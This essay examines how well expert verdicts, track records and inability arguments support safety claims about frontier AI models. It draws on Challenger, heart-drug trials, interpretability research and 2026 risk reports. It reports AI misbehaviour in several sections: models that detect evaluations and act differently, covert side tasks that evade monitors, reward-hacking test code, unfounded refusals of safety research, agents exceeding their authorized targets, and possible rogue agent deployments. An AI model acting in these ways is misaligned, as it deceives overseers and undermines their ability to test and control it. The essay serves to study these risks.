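A second argument reduces the doubt about a conclusion if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC used three arguments. The first was that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. The second was that if it didn't, it would probably be unable to lose its electric charge under known physics, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes could not grow fast enough to threaten the Earth. If two arguments each have a one in 100 chance of being flawed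 and the flaws are independent, both fail only one time in 10,000, but arguments by people who share a theory are rarely that independent.

The same calculation applies to the sample AI safety case from Buhl and colleagues, which sets a limit of one in ten million per year. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the yearly risk when it is flawed must be below one in ten thousand. That might be plausible for a model that could not do serious damage even with every safeguard removed. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of significantly more dangerous models.

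### A curve that looked like an explanation

People can also believe they understand a system when they have only fitted a curve to its past behavior. The physicist Richard Feynman found an example while helping to investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report, compares estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, a thousand times the official figure of 1 in 100,000 from NASA's managers.

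The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. With a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%, compared with about one in a million at a risk of 1 in 100,000.

Challenger was destroyed because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but gas had already eroded some of them on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

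NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion. Its first part used physics to calculate how much heat the gas would deliver to the ring. The model then assumed that erosion was proportional to this heat raised to the power 0.58, because that fitted data from a similar material. Doubling the heat would increase the erosion by about half. Some data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. The formula didn't explain why rubber should behave this way, so nobody could use it to predict when the pattern would stop holding. Challenger took off on an unusually cold morning, and cold rubber seals poorly.

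The failure rate of past launches would have been a better guide than the managers' judgment. The range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100.

Feynman thought engineers could earn confidence through understanding, and wrote that "without detailed understanding, confidence can not be attained". He described how they usually do this with aircraft engines, testing the materials first, then parts such as bearings, and finally the whole engine. By that stage they know the limits of each part and can usually trace a failure to its cause. But engineers put the shuttle's main engine together all at once, so when cracks appeared in its turbine blades, they had trouble finding out whether heat, vibration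 or something else had caused the cracks.

Understanding how a system works can replace a track record for the whole system, but that understanding still depends on track records for the parts. When engineers build a new engine in the usual way, they can trust it before it has flown because they have records on its metals and bearings, and on the physical laws that connect them.

AI companies rely heavily on *scaling laws*, which have more in common with the O-ring formula. These curves are fitted to earlier training runs and relate a language model's error in predicting text to its size, amount of training data and computing power. Suppose the error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. A tenfold increase in computing power then reduces the error by about 11%. Such curves can be very accurate over a wide range, and companies plan expensive training runs around them.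 But there is no established theory for predicting from a model's error what it will be able to do, such as whether it will write working malware. Scaling laws are a kind of track record, and how far they extend to the next model is a separate question.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the symptom

Medicine has tested many mechanisms that seemed convincing. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats. Doctors therefore expected the drugs to save lives and prescribed them widely.

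The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared encainide and flecainide with a placebo in patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took either drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the extra beats as doctors expected but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they can also cause fatal rhythms in a damaged heart.

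An individual doctor was unlikely to discover this. Heart attack patients sometimes die whatever drug they take, and a doctor who saw the extra beats disappear had reason to think the treatment was working. AI developers face a similar risk if they train a model to stop producing a warning sign and take its disappearance as proof that they have removed the cause.

Many supporters of evidence-based medicine concluded that doctors should rank reasoning from mechanisms well below randomized trials. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson replied in 2007 that medicine normally needs both kinds of evidence. A trial or survey can show that people who take a drug do better or worse, and a mechanism helps show that the drug is responsible. Critics point out that doctors used anesthetics successfully for a long time without knowing how they worked, so knowing the mechanism can't always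 be necessary.

Their argument seems strongest when doctors have to apply a trial's result to people who were not in it. The patients in CAST had hearts damaged by a heart attack. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people with otherwise healthy hearts, partly because the danger seems to come from the drug's effect on damaged tissue. Doctors corrected their view of the mechanism because of the trial, and the corrected view helps them decide where the trial's result applies.

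For AI catastrophes, this combination is only partly available. Developers can run thousands of experiments on how a model responds to particular requests, but they can't run a trial with catastrophes as the outcome. So they could miss an error in the last step, from the measured behavior to the disaster, which is where the heart doctors went wrong.

### How much do researchers understand about frontier models?

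Engineers can read every number inside an AI model they have built, but they mostly don't know what the numbers do. A language model contains a very large number of simple units called neurons, and training sets the strength of their connections without anyone deciding what each neuron is for. The field that tries to find out is called *interpretability*.

Researchers have recently become more optimistic about understanding the parts of neural networks. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in an image model that reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they don't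 have enough neurons to represent each concept separately.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks this explanation was mostly wrong. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Functions that had looked unrelated often turned out to be connected. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have strange extra functions until researchers noticed that it was predicting the word "boat".

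*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similar view by examining what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the subject is the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John.

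These results fall far short of the locksmith's knowledge. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. The results also explain the parts better than they explain how the parts work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even a simple piece of knowledge depends on a combination of them. The designers of Castle Bravo overlooked one reaction, and if 2% to 4% of the jobs remain unexplained, a network with a million of them has 20,000 to 40,000 that could matter.

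An apparent explanation of how a system works may not be real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because it ran a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. Several popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random connections, which have learned nothing. A method that finds convincing concepts in both trained and random networks doesn't distinguish between them, just as an assessor who calls every model safe doesn't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, state their uncertainty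 and test them against specific alternatives.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. That team's main long-term aim had been to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. An expert would need almost exactly that kind of understanding to judge an untested case. The team now favors work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

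Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but there were other reasons for the change. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what they write. The change therefore doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, and Cammarata's results are a reason to keep trying. But it does mean an assessor who calls a frontier model safe in 2026 cannot claim to understand it fully.

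Assessors instead have a growing set of tools that give partial views of how a system works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built from two copies of a language model. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate. During tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity registered that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention it. This matters to anyone relying on the tests because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

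The training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They also tried the instrument on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents using the instrument were better at working out what was wrong with the model than agents using other tools.

Such a tool can give strong evidence of danger when it finds a problem that other methods confirm. How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the tool gives false assurance. Unless developers understand the whole model, they can learn that rate only from the tool's track record on models with known faults. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

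## Does accuracy on earlier AI models validate a judgment about the next one?

An AI assessor's track record always comes from earlier models. Suppose an assessor has called 12 models safe over three years, and none is known to have caused a catastrophe. The assessor now calls a thirteenth safe, and the company would like to conclude that someone who was right 12 times is probably right again.

An assessor's accuracy on earlier AI models supports their judgment about the next one only if the new model belongs to the same reference class, someone has checked the earlier verdicts, and the assessor's method works as well on the new model as it did on the earlier ones. All three conditions can fail even if the assessor is as skilled and careful as before.

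### What can change between one model and the next

A jump in capability can put a new model outside the reference class of earlier models. An assessor who has seen 12 models fail to break into a well-defended network has had no practice in recognizing one that can. If all 12 were harmless, the record cannot measure how often the assessor calls dangerous models safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists 19 Claude models, and it took little skill to see that the earliest ones could not cause a catastrophe.

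A new training method can have the same effect. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on very long or real-world tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the training environments for this danger. The model failed to grade a few, and none of the rest scored above 18 out of 100. If a company started training models on such tasks, its experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to the results.

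Tests can also become too easy. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved each of the 22 medium and hard challenges in Irregular's simplest set of hacking tests at least once. No later model could improve on that count. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 20, although Irregular found it much stronger on harder tasks. Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability had also begun to "saturate" by August 2026, Webull reports.

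An assessor's method may stop working because models recognize that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about whether it was in a test about as often as Opus 4.5 did, and this had a moderate effect on its behavior, mainly on its willingness to go along with harmful requests. If a later model recognizes tests more often, or does so without writing it down, the same assessors can get a misleading answer from the same tests.

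Some harms take a long time to appear. Suppose a kind of fault has a 50% chance of appearing within a year of release, and a fault that is still hidden is equally likely to appear at any time. After three months, 84% of such faults would still be hidden. The earlier model most similar to a new one is usually the most recent, so its faults have had the least time to appear.

The absence of known harm also doesn't mean that anyone has checked for it. Anthropic uses filters to stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*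 (2026), the company revised this rating retroactively after noticing the gap. Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. The blogger thezvi, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but did not expect the company to reveal them all.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

Anthropic used a track record to judge a new model in the "Experience with prior models" section of its February report. It wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 had hidden, dangerous goals that it pursued consistently across many situations.

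Anthropic reasoned that people had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models widely, including for important work, so it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had such goals. It had seen none, and inferred that its usual way of building models tends not to produce such goals. Because Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, Anthropic considered it unlikely to be dramatically different. It thought its tests would probably have caught a smaller change for the worse.

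According to Anthropic, experience with an earlier model supports a judgment about the next one only if the two had similar training, the earlier model is not dramatically less capable, and a serious effort to find significant warning signs in it found none. The company says this is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show that all its future models will be safe. For example, someone could sabotage the training data even if the training method stayed the same.

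In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) set conditions for applying its analysis to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

Stating the conditions lets people notice when the argument no longer applies, but outsiders can't easily check whether Opus 4.6 met them. Anthropic says the two models differed "to a moderate degree in several ways" and has redacted some details to protect its intellectual property. The difference was large in at least one relevant respect: Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at avoiding attention when instructed to carry out a suspicious side task during normal work. Anthropic found this concerning but not serious enough to undermine its other conclusions.

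How much the lack of warning signs proves depends on what a dangerous model would do. Anthropic considers the possibility of a model that decides it cannot risk being caught and does nothing noticeable for many months. Suppose a quarter of models with dangerous goals would be this patient, and there is a 90% chance that somebody would have caught any of the others by now. The chance of seeing no warning signs from a dangerous model is then:

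0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.325

If safe models never produce such signs, their absence has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favor of safety. Without the patient models, the ratio would be 10. Anthropic estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious faults in its models at any time. But even if they caught every impatient model, the ratio could not exceed 4. Anthropic thinks a patient model is very unlikely to appear without earlier, clumsier failures that would reveal the problem. The argument relies heavily on this belief, which use without incident cannot confirm.

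Uneventful conversations with the same model may also not be independent of one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an extreme case in which any number of successful tests provides no more evidence than one.

Anthropic also relied on its experience with Opus 4.5 when it had that model and earlier ones run or score some of the tests of Opus 4.6. It trusted them mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their work, but also because of how Opus 4.5 had behaved in use. A hidden fault in Opus 4.5 could therefore have affected the verdict on its successor too.

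METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several parts of the argument weak. Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehavior, and METR worried that the model's awareness of being tested had made the results less reliable. METR also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use comes from the model being judged, so it doesn't depend on how closely that model resembles earlier ones, but it is available only after release.

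### Why the rating changed

Anthropic's risk ratings rose within months. In an April 2026 report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still called the overall risk very low, "but higher than for previous models". It had found ways the model's alignment failed, and said it would need to make faster progress on protective measures to keep risks low. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

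The April report helps explain the increase. February's argument depended on an earlier model without significant warning signs, but Anthropic now had a model with known failures. Its protective measures also had to keep up with more capable models. The verdict on Opus 4.6 may still have been correct, since the later ratings covered other models. But anyone who assumed six months later that the risk was still "very low" would have underestimated it as Anthropic now saw it.

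### A network that only the next model could break into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a much larger change between two generations of OpenAI models. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for testing how well a model can hack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in.

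AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate at 78%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth run.

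The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, so the public version might have refused to take part. But AISI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards too, so safeguards can't explain why the older model failed.

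Irregular found a similar jump with different tests. It had judged GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. An assessor who had expected another small improvement would have been badly wrong.

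Behavior can change just as much, and sometimes for the better. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Someone who judged the new model by the old one would have underestimated its hacking ability and overestimated how often it would go beyond its authorized target.

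AISI's own staff had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", the journalist Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. They could still measure the new models, because they had built a harder test and it detected the change. But their forecast was wrong, so skill at measuring the current model is weak evidence of skill at predicting the next one.

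### Replacing a system with a better one

Engineers face a similar problem when they replace a safety system with one they think is better. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how far the old system's record supports a claim about its replacement. One of their examples is software that must shut down a nuclear reactor if it overheats.

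Suppose the old system fails in a known share of emergencies, p, and the engineers' confidence that the new system fails no more often is c. If they are right, the new system's failure rate is at most p. If they are wrong, they know only that it is higher than p, and a fully cautious engineer has to allow for a system that fails every time. Averaging the two cases gives:

worst-case failure probability = c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p)

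If the old system fails once in 1,000 emergencies and the engineers are 99% confident that its replacement is no worse, the worst-case failure rate for the replacement is about 1.1%, or 11 times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the engineers are wrong, so the worst case would still be 1% even if the old system never failed. If the engineers were certain that the replacement was no worse, they could still claim only the old rate of one in 1,000, because the replacement might not be any better.

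The same formula applies to an assessor's method, where p is the assessor's false-assurance rate on earlier models and c is the listener's confidence that the rate is no higher on the new one. The table assumes that p is 5%, that the assessor still clears 95% of safe models, and that the company starts with its usual 20% risk.

| Confidence that the method works as well as before | Worst-case false-assurance rate | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Remaining risk |
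|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 19 | 1.3% |
| 99% | 6% | 16 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.7 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 6.6 | 3.7% |
| 80% | 24% | 4.0 | 5.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.8 | 12.1% |

The miss rate on earlier models is also uncertain in practice. If an assessor has caught all of 59 dangerous models, a listener can be about 95% confident that the assessor misses 5% or less. Suppose the listener is also 90% confident that the method works equally well on the new model. In the worst case the two doubts add up, so the listener can be only 85% confident in both claims together, and the remaining risk rises from 3.7% to 4.8%.

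Littlewood and colleagues recognize that the worst case can be extremely pessimistic. A method that has become less reliable will usually still catch some dangerous models. If it missed half, 90% confidence would leave a risk of 2.4% instead of 3.7%. But the method could also fail completely, because a dangerous model that recognized every test and behaved perfectly would be judged safe every time.

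Anthropic has a language model check its staff's use of Claude for harmful actions. In one trial, this monitor caught all 37 simple attacks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had generated, which puts the 95% upper limit on its miss rate at about 8%. Applying this figure to Opus 4.6 assumes that the newer model's attacks would be no harder to spot. Opus 4.6 is better at carrying out side tasks unnoticed, which is a specific reason to doubt that assumption. Anthropic called these trials an early pilot, and also tested the monitor on other attacks.

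#### Better systems can be harder to test

Littlewood and colleagues also found that people can be too optimistic about a new system even when they are certain it is better than the old one. This can happen when they take the natural and seemingly cautious approach of starting with their beliefs about the old system's failure rate and updating them as the new system passes tests.

Suppose the old system was equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 10,000 or one in ten. At the higher rate, it would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 tests, so passing them all would lower its expected failure rate to about one in 10,000. Now suppose the new system is equally likely to have a rate of one in 10,000 or one in 100. Before testing, it looks safer than the old system because its higher possible rate is ten times lower. But a system that fails in one of every 100 emergencies has a 37%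 chance of passing 100 tests. If the new system passes them all, its expected failure rate is about 28 in 10,000, which is 27 times what the engineers would have calculated from their beliefs about the old system.

When a new AI model misbehaves less often than its predecessor, the faults that remain may be the ones that are harder to find. The new model may then pass tests that would have exposed the older one, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

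### When neighboring generations are informative

Ignoring earlier models would also be a mistake. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) criticizes an engineering standard that accepts past experience only from an identical system used under identical conditions. The paper argues that this is too strict because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. Earlier work it describes found that an autonomous vehicle moving to a new environment may need far fewer failure-free test miles if engineers can use its record from the old one.

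They also explain where confidence in an improvement can come from. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too, which is a strong reason to think it is no worse. If they fix known bugs, their confidence should depend on how often such fixes have made similar systems worse. If they build a new system with better methods, it will probably be better, but good methods can occasionally produce a poor system.

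AI companies make all these kinds of changes. Adding a filter to an existing model resembles adding a safety monitor. An assessor's earlier verdict on the model should mostly still hold. Training a larger model is closer to building a new system. Gradual releases help because each step is smaller and the company can learn from one model's use before it releases the next.

Some neighboring models have performed very similarly. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. AISI took this as confirmation of a trend. Both models completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos later completed it in six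 of ten. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish these rates reliably, but the newer version also solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had passed.

Failures also often overlap between generations. Anthropic says that the minor faults it saw after releasing models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code just to pass particular tests, had generally shown up in testing before release. The closest thing to an exception was that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons, which Anthropic missed but AISI found before release. This track record is evidence that testing finds common, minor faults, but much weaker evidence that it would find a rare fault that a model is trying to hide.

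A company could estimate how confident to be in a method by counting how often it has kept working after a change of model. If it has worked equally well after each of ten changes, someone who began by thinking every success rate equally likely should be about 92% confident that it will do so after the next one. This assumes that somebody checked the method after each change and that the next change is similar to the others. The second assumption doesn't always hold, since the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was unlike the one before it.

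Testing the method on the new generation gives better evidence. Researchers can deliberately train dangerous versions of the new model and see whether assessors who don't know which versions are dangerous can identify them. Suppose the company is 90% confident that the method still catches 95% of dangerous models, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it catches only half. If the assessors identify all three dangerous versions in a test, the company's confidence in the 95% rate rises to 98%.

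Anthropic has trained misaligned models for research and found it hard to produce ones that hid their goals well. In one study, researchers needed intensive extra training to stop a model from readily confessing its objective. But most of this work used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, which are less capable than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic treats the results as only some evidence about its newer models. Faults that researchers create on purpose may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident, even in the newest model.

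## Is "it cannot do this" a safer judgment to rely on?

An assessor may have no idea how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe but still know that it can't do something a catastrophe would require, such as writing working code. The assessor can judge this without predicting what the model or its users will choose to do.

### Why developers started with inability

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system could not cause one in any realistic setting, that safeguards such as monitoring would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do great harm, or that a credible AI advisor has judged it safe. They expected developers to begin with the first argument and to need the others, in roughly that order, as models improved.

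The argument that a model cannot do something needs the fewest facts. To estimate the whole risk, a company has to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards would fail, and what the model itself might try to do. If the model really lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, none of these matter for that harm, because the model couldn't cause it even if every safeguard were off and a criminal were using it.

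People can also check for an ability by trying to use it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might do this for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model and starts with the easiest, since a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a hard one. In one example, a person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The developer then chooses stand-ins for the real attack, such as breaking into a practice system, and compares the model's results with those of apprentices.

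A finding that a model cannot do a task can hold despite mistakes in the test if the margin is wide. If apprentices solve 60% of the exercises and the model solves 5%, better prompts might have doubled the model's score without changing the conclusion. The physicists who concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere also had a wide margin.

According to Goemans and colleagues, developers in 2024 relied mostly, explicitly or implicitly, on the argument that their models were unable to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues used the same argument in their sample safety case, though they did not claim that such a case would be good enough even for the next few models. By 2026, the argument no longer worked for some serious harms. OpenAI's newest models could break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes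 that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A company whose agents can do this has to argue that they wouldn't try or that its safeguards would stop them.

In July 2026, Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI research, which now depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

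### One success is enough to refute it

Although a single success proves that a model can do something, no number of failures can rule it out, because "cannot" covers every prompt, every tool, any budget an attacker could afford, and whatever improvements people make after the test.

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who try 100 times have about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. If users later make 10,000 attempts, at least one is almost certain to succeed. The testers were right that the model nearly always fails, but the company needs the stronger claim that it cannot do the task.

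Repeating a method more often doesn't help if the testers have missed a better one. Clymer and colleagues think it could be hard to justify the claim that they haven't, because testers are unlikely to think of everything that attackers will. For example, attackers can connect the model to scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools or work in steps. Testers will rarely find the best scaffolding for a task, so they have to argue that they are about as good at building it as the attackers, or that somebody will notice better scaffolding in time to repeat the assessment.

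Goemans and colleagues want developers to write down such possible failures of the argument, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. They also separate familiar kinds of cyberattack, which a developer can list and test, from kinds that nobody has seen yet. Because the unseen kinds can't be tested, the template relies on developers to watch for new attacks after release and revise the safety case when one appears. That part of the case is a commitment to keep monitoring, and its value depends on whether the developer could still act in time.

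### A likelier claim can come from an equally uninformative expert

"This model cannot break into a hospital's network without human help" is more likely to be true than "this model is safe", since a safe model would have to be unable to do this or at least reliably refrain from it. An assessor who makes only the narrower claim will therefore be right more often, but that doesn't make the assessor's word better evidence.

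In the earlier example, the company thought its model was 80% likely to be safe and gave its expert a 50% chance of being informed. The expert's "safe" had a likelihood ratio of 1.95 and raised the 80% to 89%. If the company already thinks it 95% likely that the model can't break into the hospital unaided, an "it cannot" from the expert with the same likelihood ratio raises that to 97.4%. This sounds much more reassuring than 89% because the company started at 95%, and the expert's judgment added only 2.4 percentage points.

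The company still needs to know how often this assessor says "it cannot" about models that can. It should also consider what the narrower claim leaves out, since a model that can't break into a hospital by itself may still greatly help a person who is trying to.

### How have such judgments turned out?

In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a test of hundreds of original mathematics problems, on which AI models of the time had little success. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed some of the problems and called them extremely challenging. He said that "in the near term basically the only way to solve them", without a real expert in the area, was to have someone like a graduate student in a related field work on them, perhaps with the help of AI and algebra software (Creative Collaboration, *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and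 PhDs alike*, 2024).

AI systems solved such problems without a graduate student's help. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* reports that by the end of 2025, about 13 months after the launch, they were solving extremely hard problems designed for top human experts. They had also solved several previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Whether Tao was wrong depends on how long "the near term" is. Even a distinguished expert's judgment can't be scored if it has no date.

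Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did give dates and probabilities when she forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than roughly 40. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and her forecast felt "much too conservative". Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take people about a working week.

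A working week is close to 40 hours, so AI had reached about the top of Cotra's range a month early. METR had changed its tasks by then, which makes the comparison rough. Even a calibrated forecaster should see results above an 80% mark one time in five, so this outcome alone doesn't show that Cotra was overconfident. But anyone who had treated the median as a safe upper limit would have been wrong within the year.

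Some doubts about AI have held up. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, METR estimated that it could complete 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability. A curve in the well-known AI 2027 scenario reached four hours by the end of that year. β-redex, an anonymous LessWrong commenter with no special standing, replied to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, that they could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's figure in 2025. The prediction was right. Even Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, reached only about an hour at that reliability.

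Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that many people have overestimated AI by extrapolating from tests. Naam compared estimates of the length of tasks that the same models can complete with 80% reliability. The lengths inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times Google's. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam says its models may be further ahead. But someone who predicted in 2025 that AI would still struggle with long, messy projects in late 2026 could cite these figures as support.

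Few people go back to check a prediction that AI can't do something, while a famous expert's mistake gets repeated for years. Imagine that 100 experts say AI won't do something within a year, and 80 of them are right. If people remember half of the wrong predictions and one in 20 of the correct ones, they will remember ten wrong and four correct. They will then think such judgments are wrong 71% of the time, when the real figure is 20%. The cases here can't supply an error rate either, because they are a handful that happened to leave a written record.

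They do suggest that the errors come from predicting how long a limit will last, rather than from observing the limit itself. The models of November 2024 did fail at most of the FrontierMath problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 did have a time horizon of around five hours when METR tested it. But Cotra's median forecast was too low, and the staff of the UK AI Security Institute had expected their hardest network to hold for longer.

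### Giving assessors something to find

Unlike assessors of catastrophic risk, who can't practice on catastrophes, assessors of ability can practice on models whose abilities somebody has deliberately hidden. Researchers know the right answer, as they do in a study of fingerprint examiners, so they can count how often the assessors find it.

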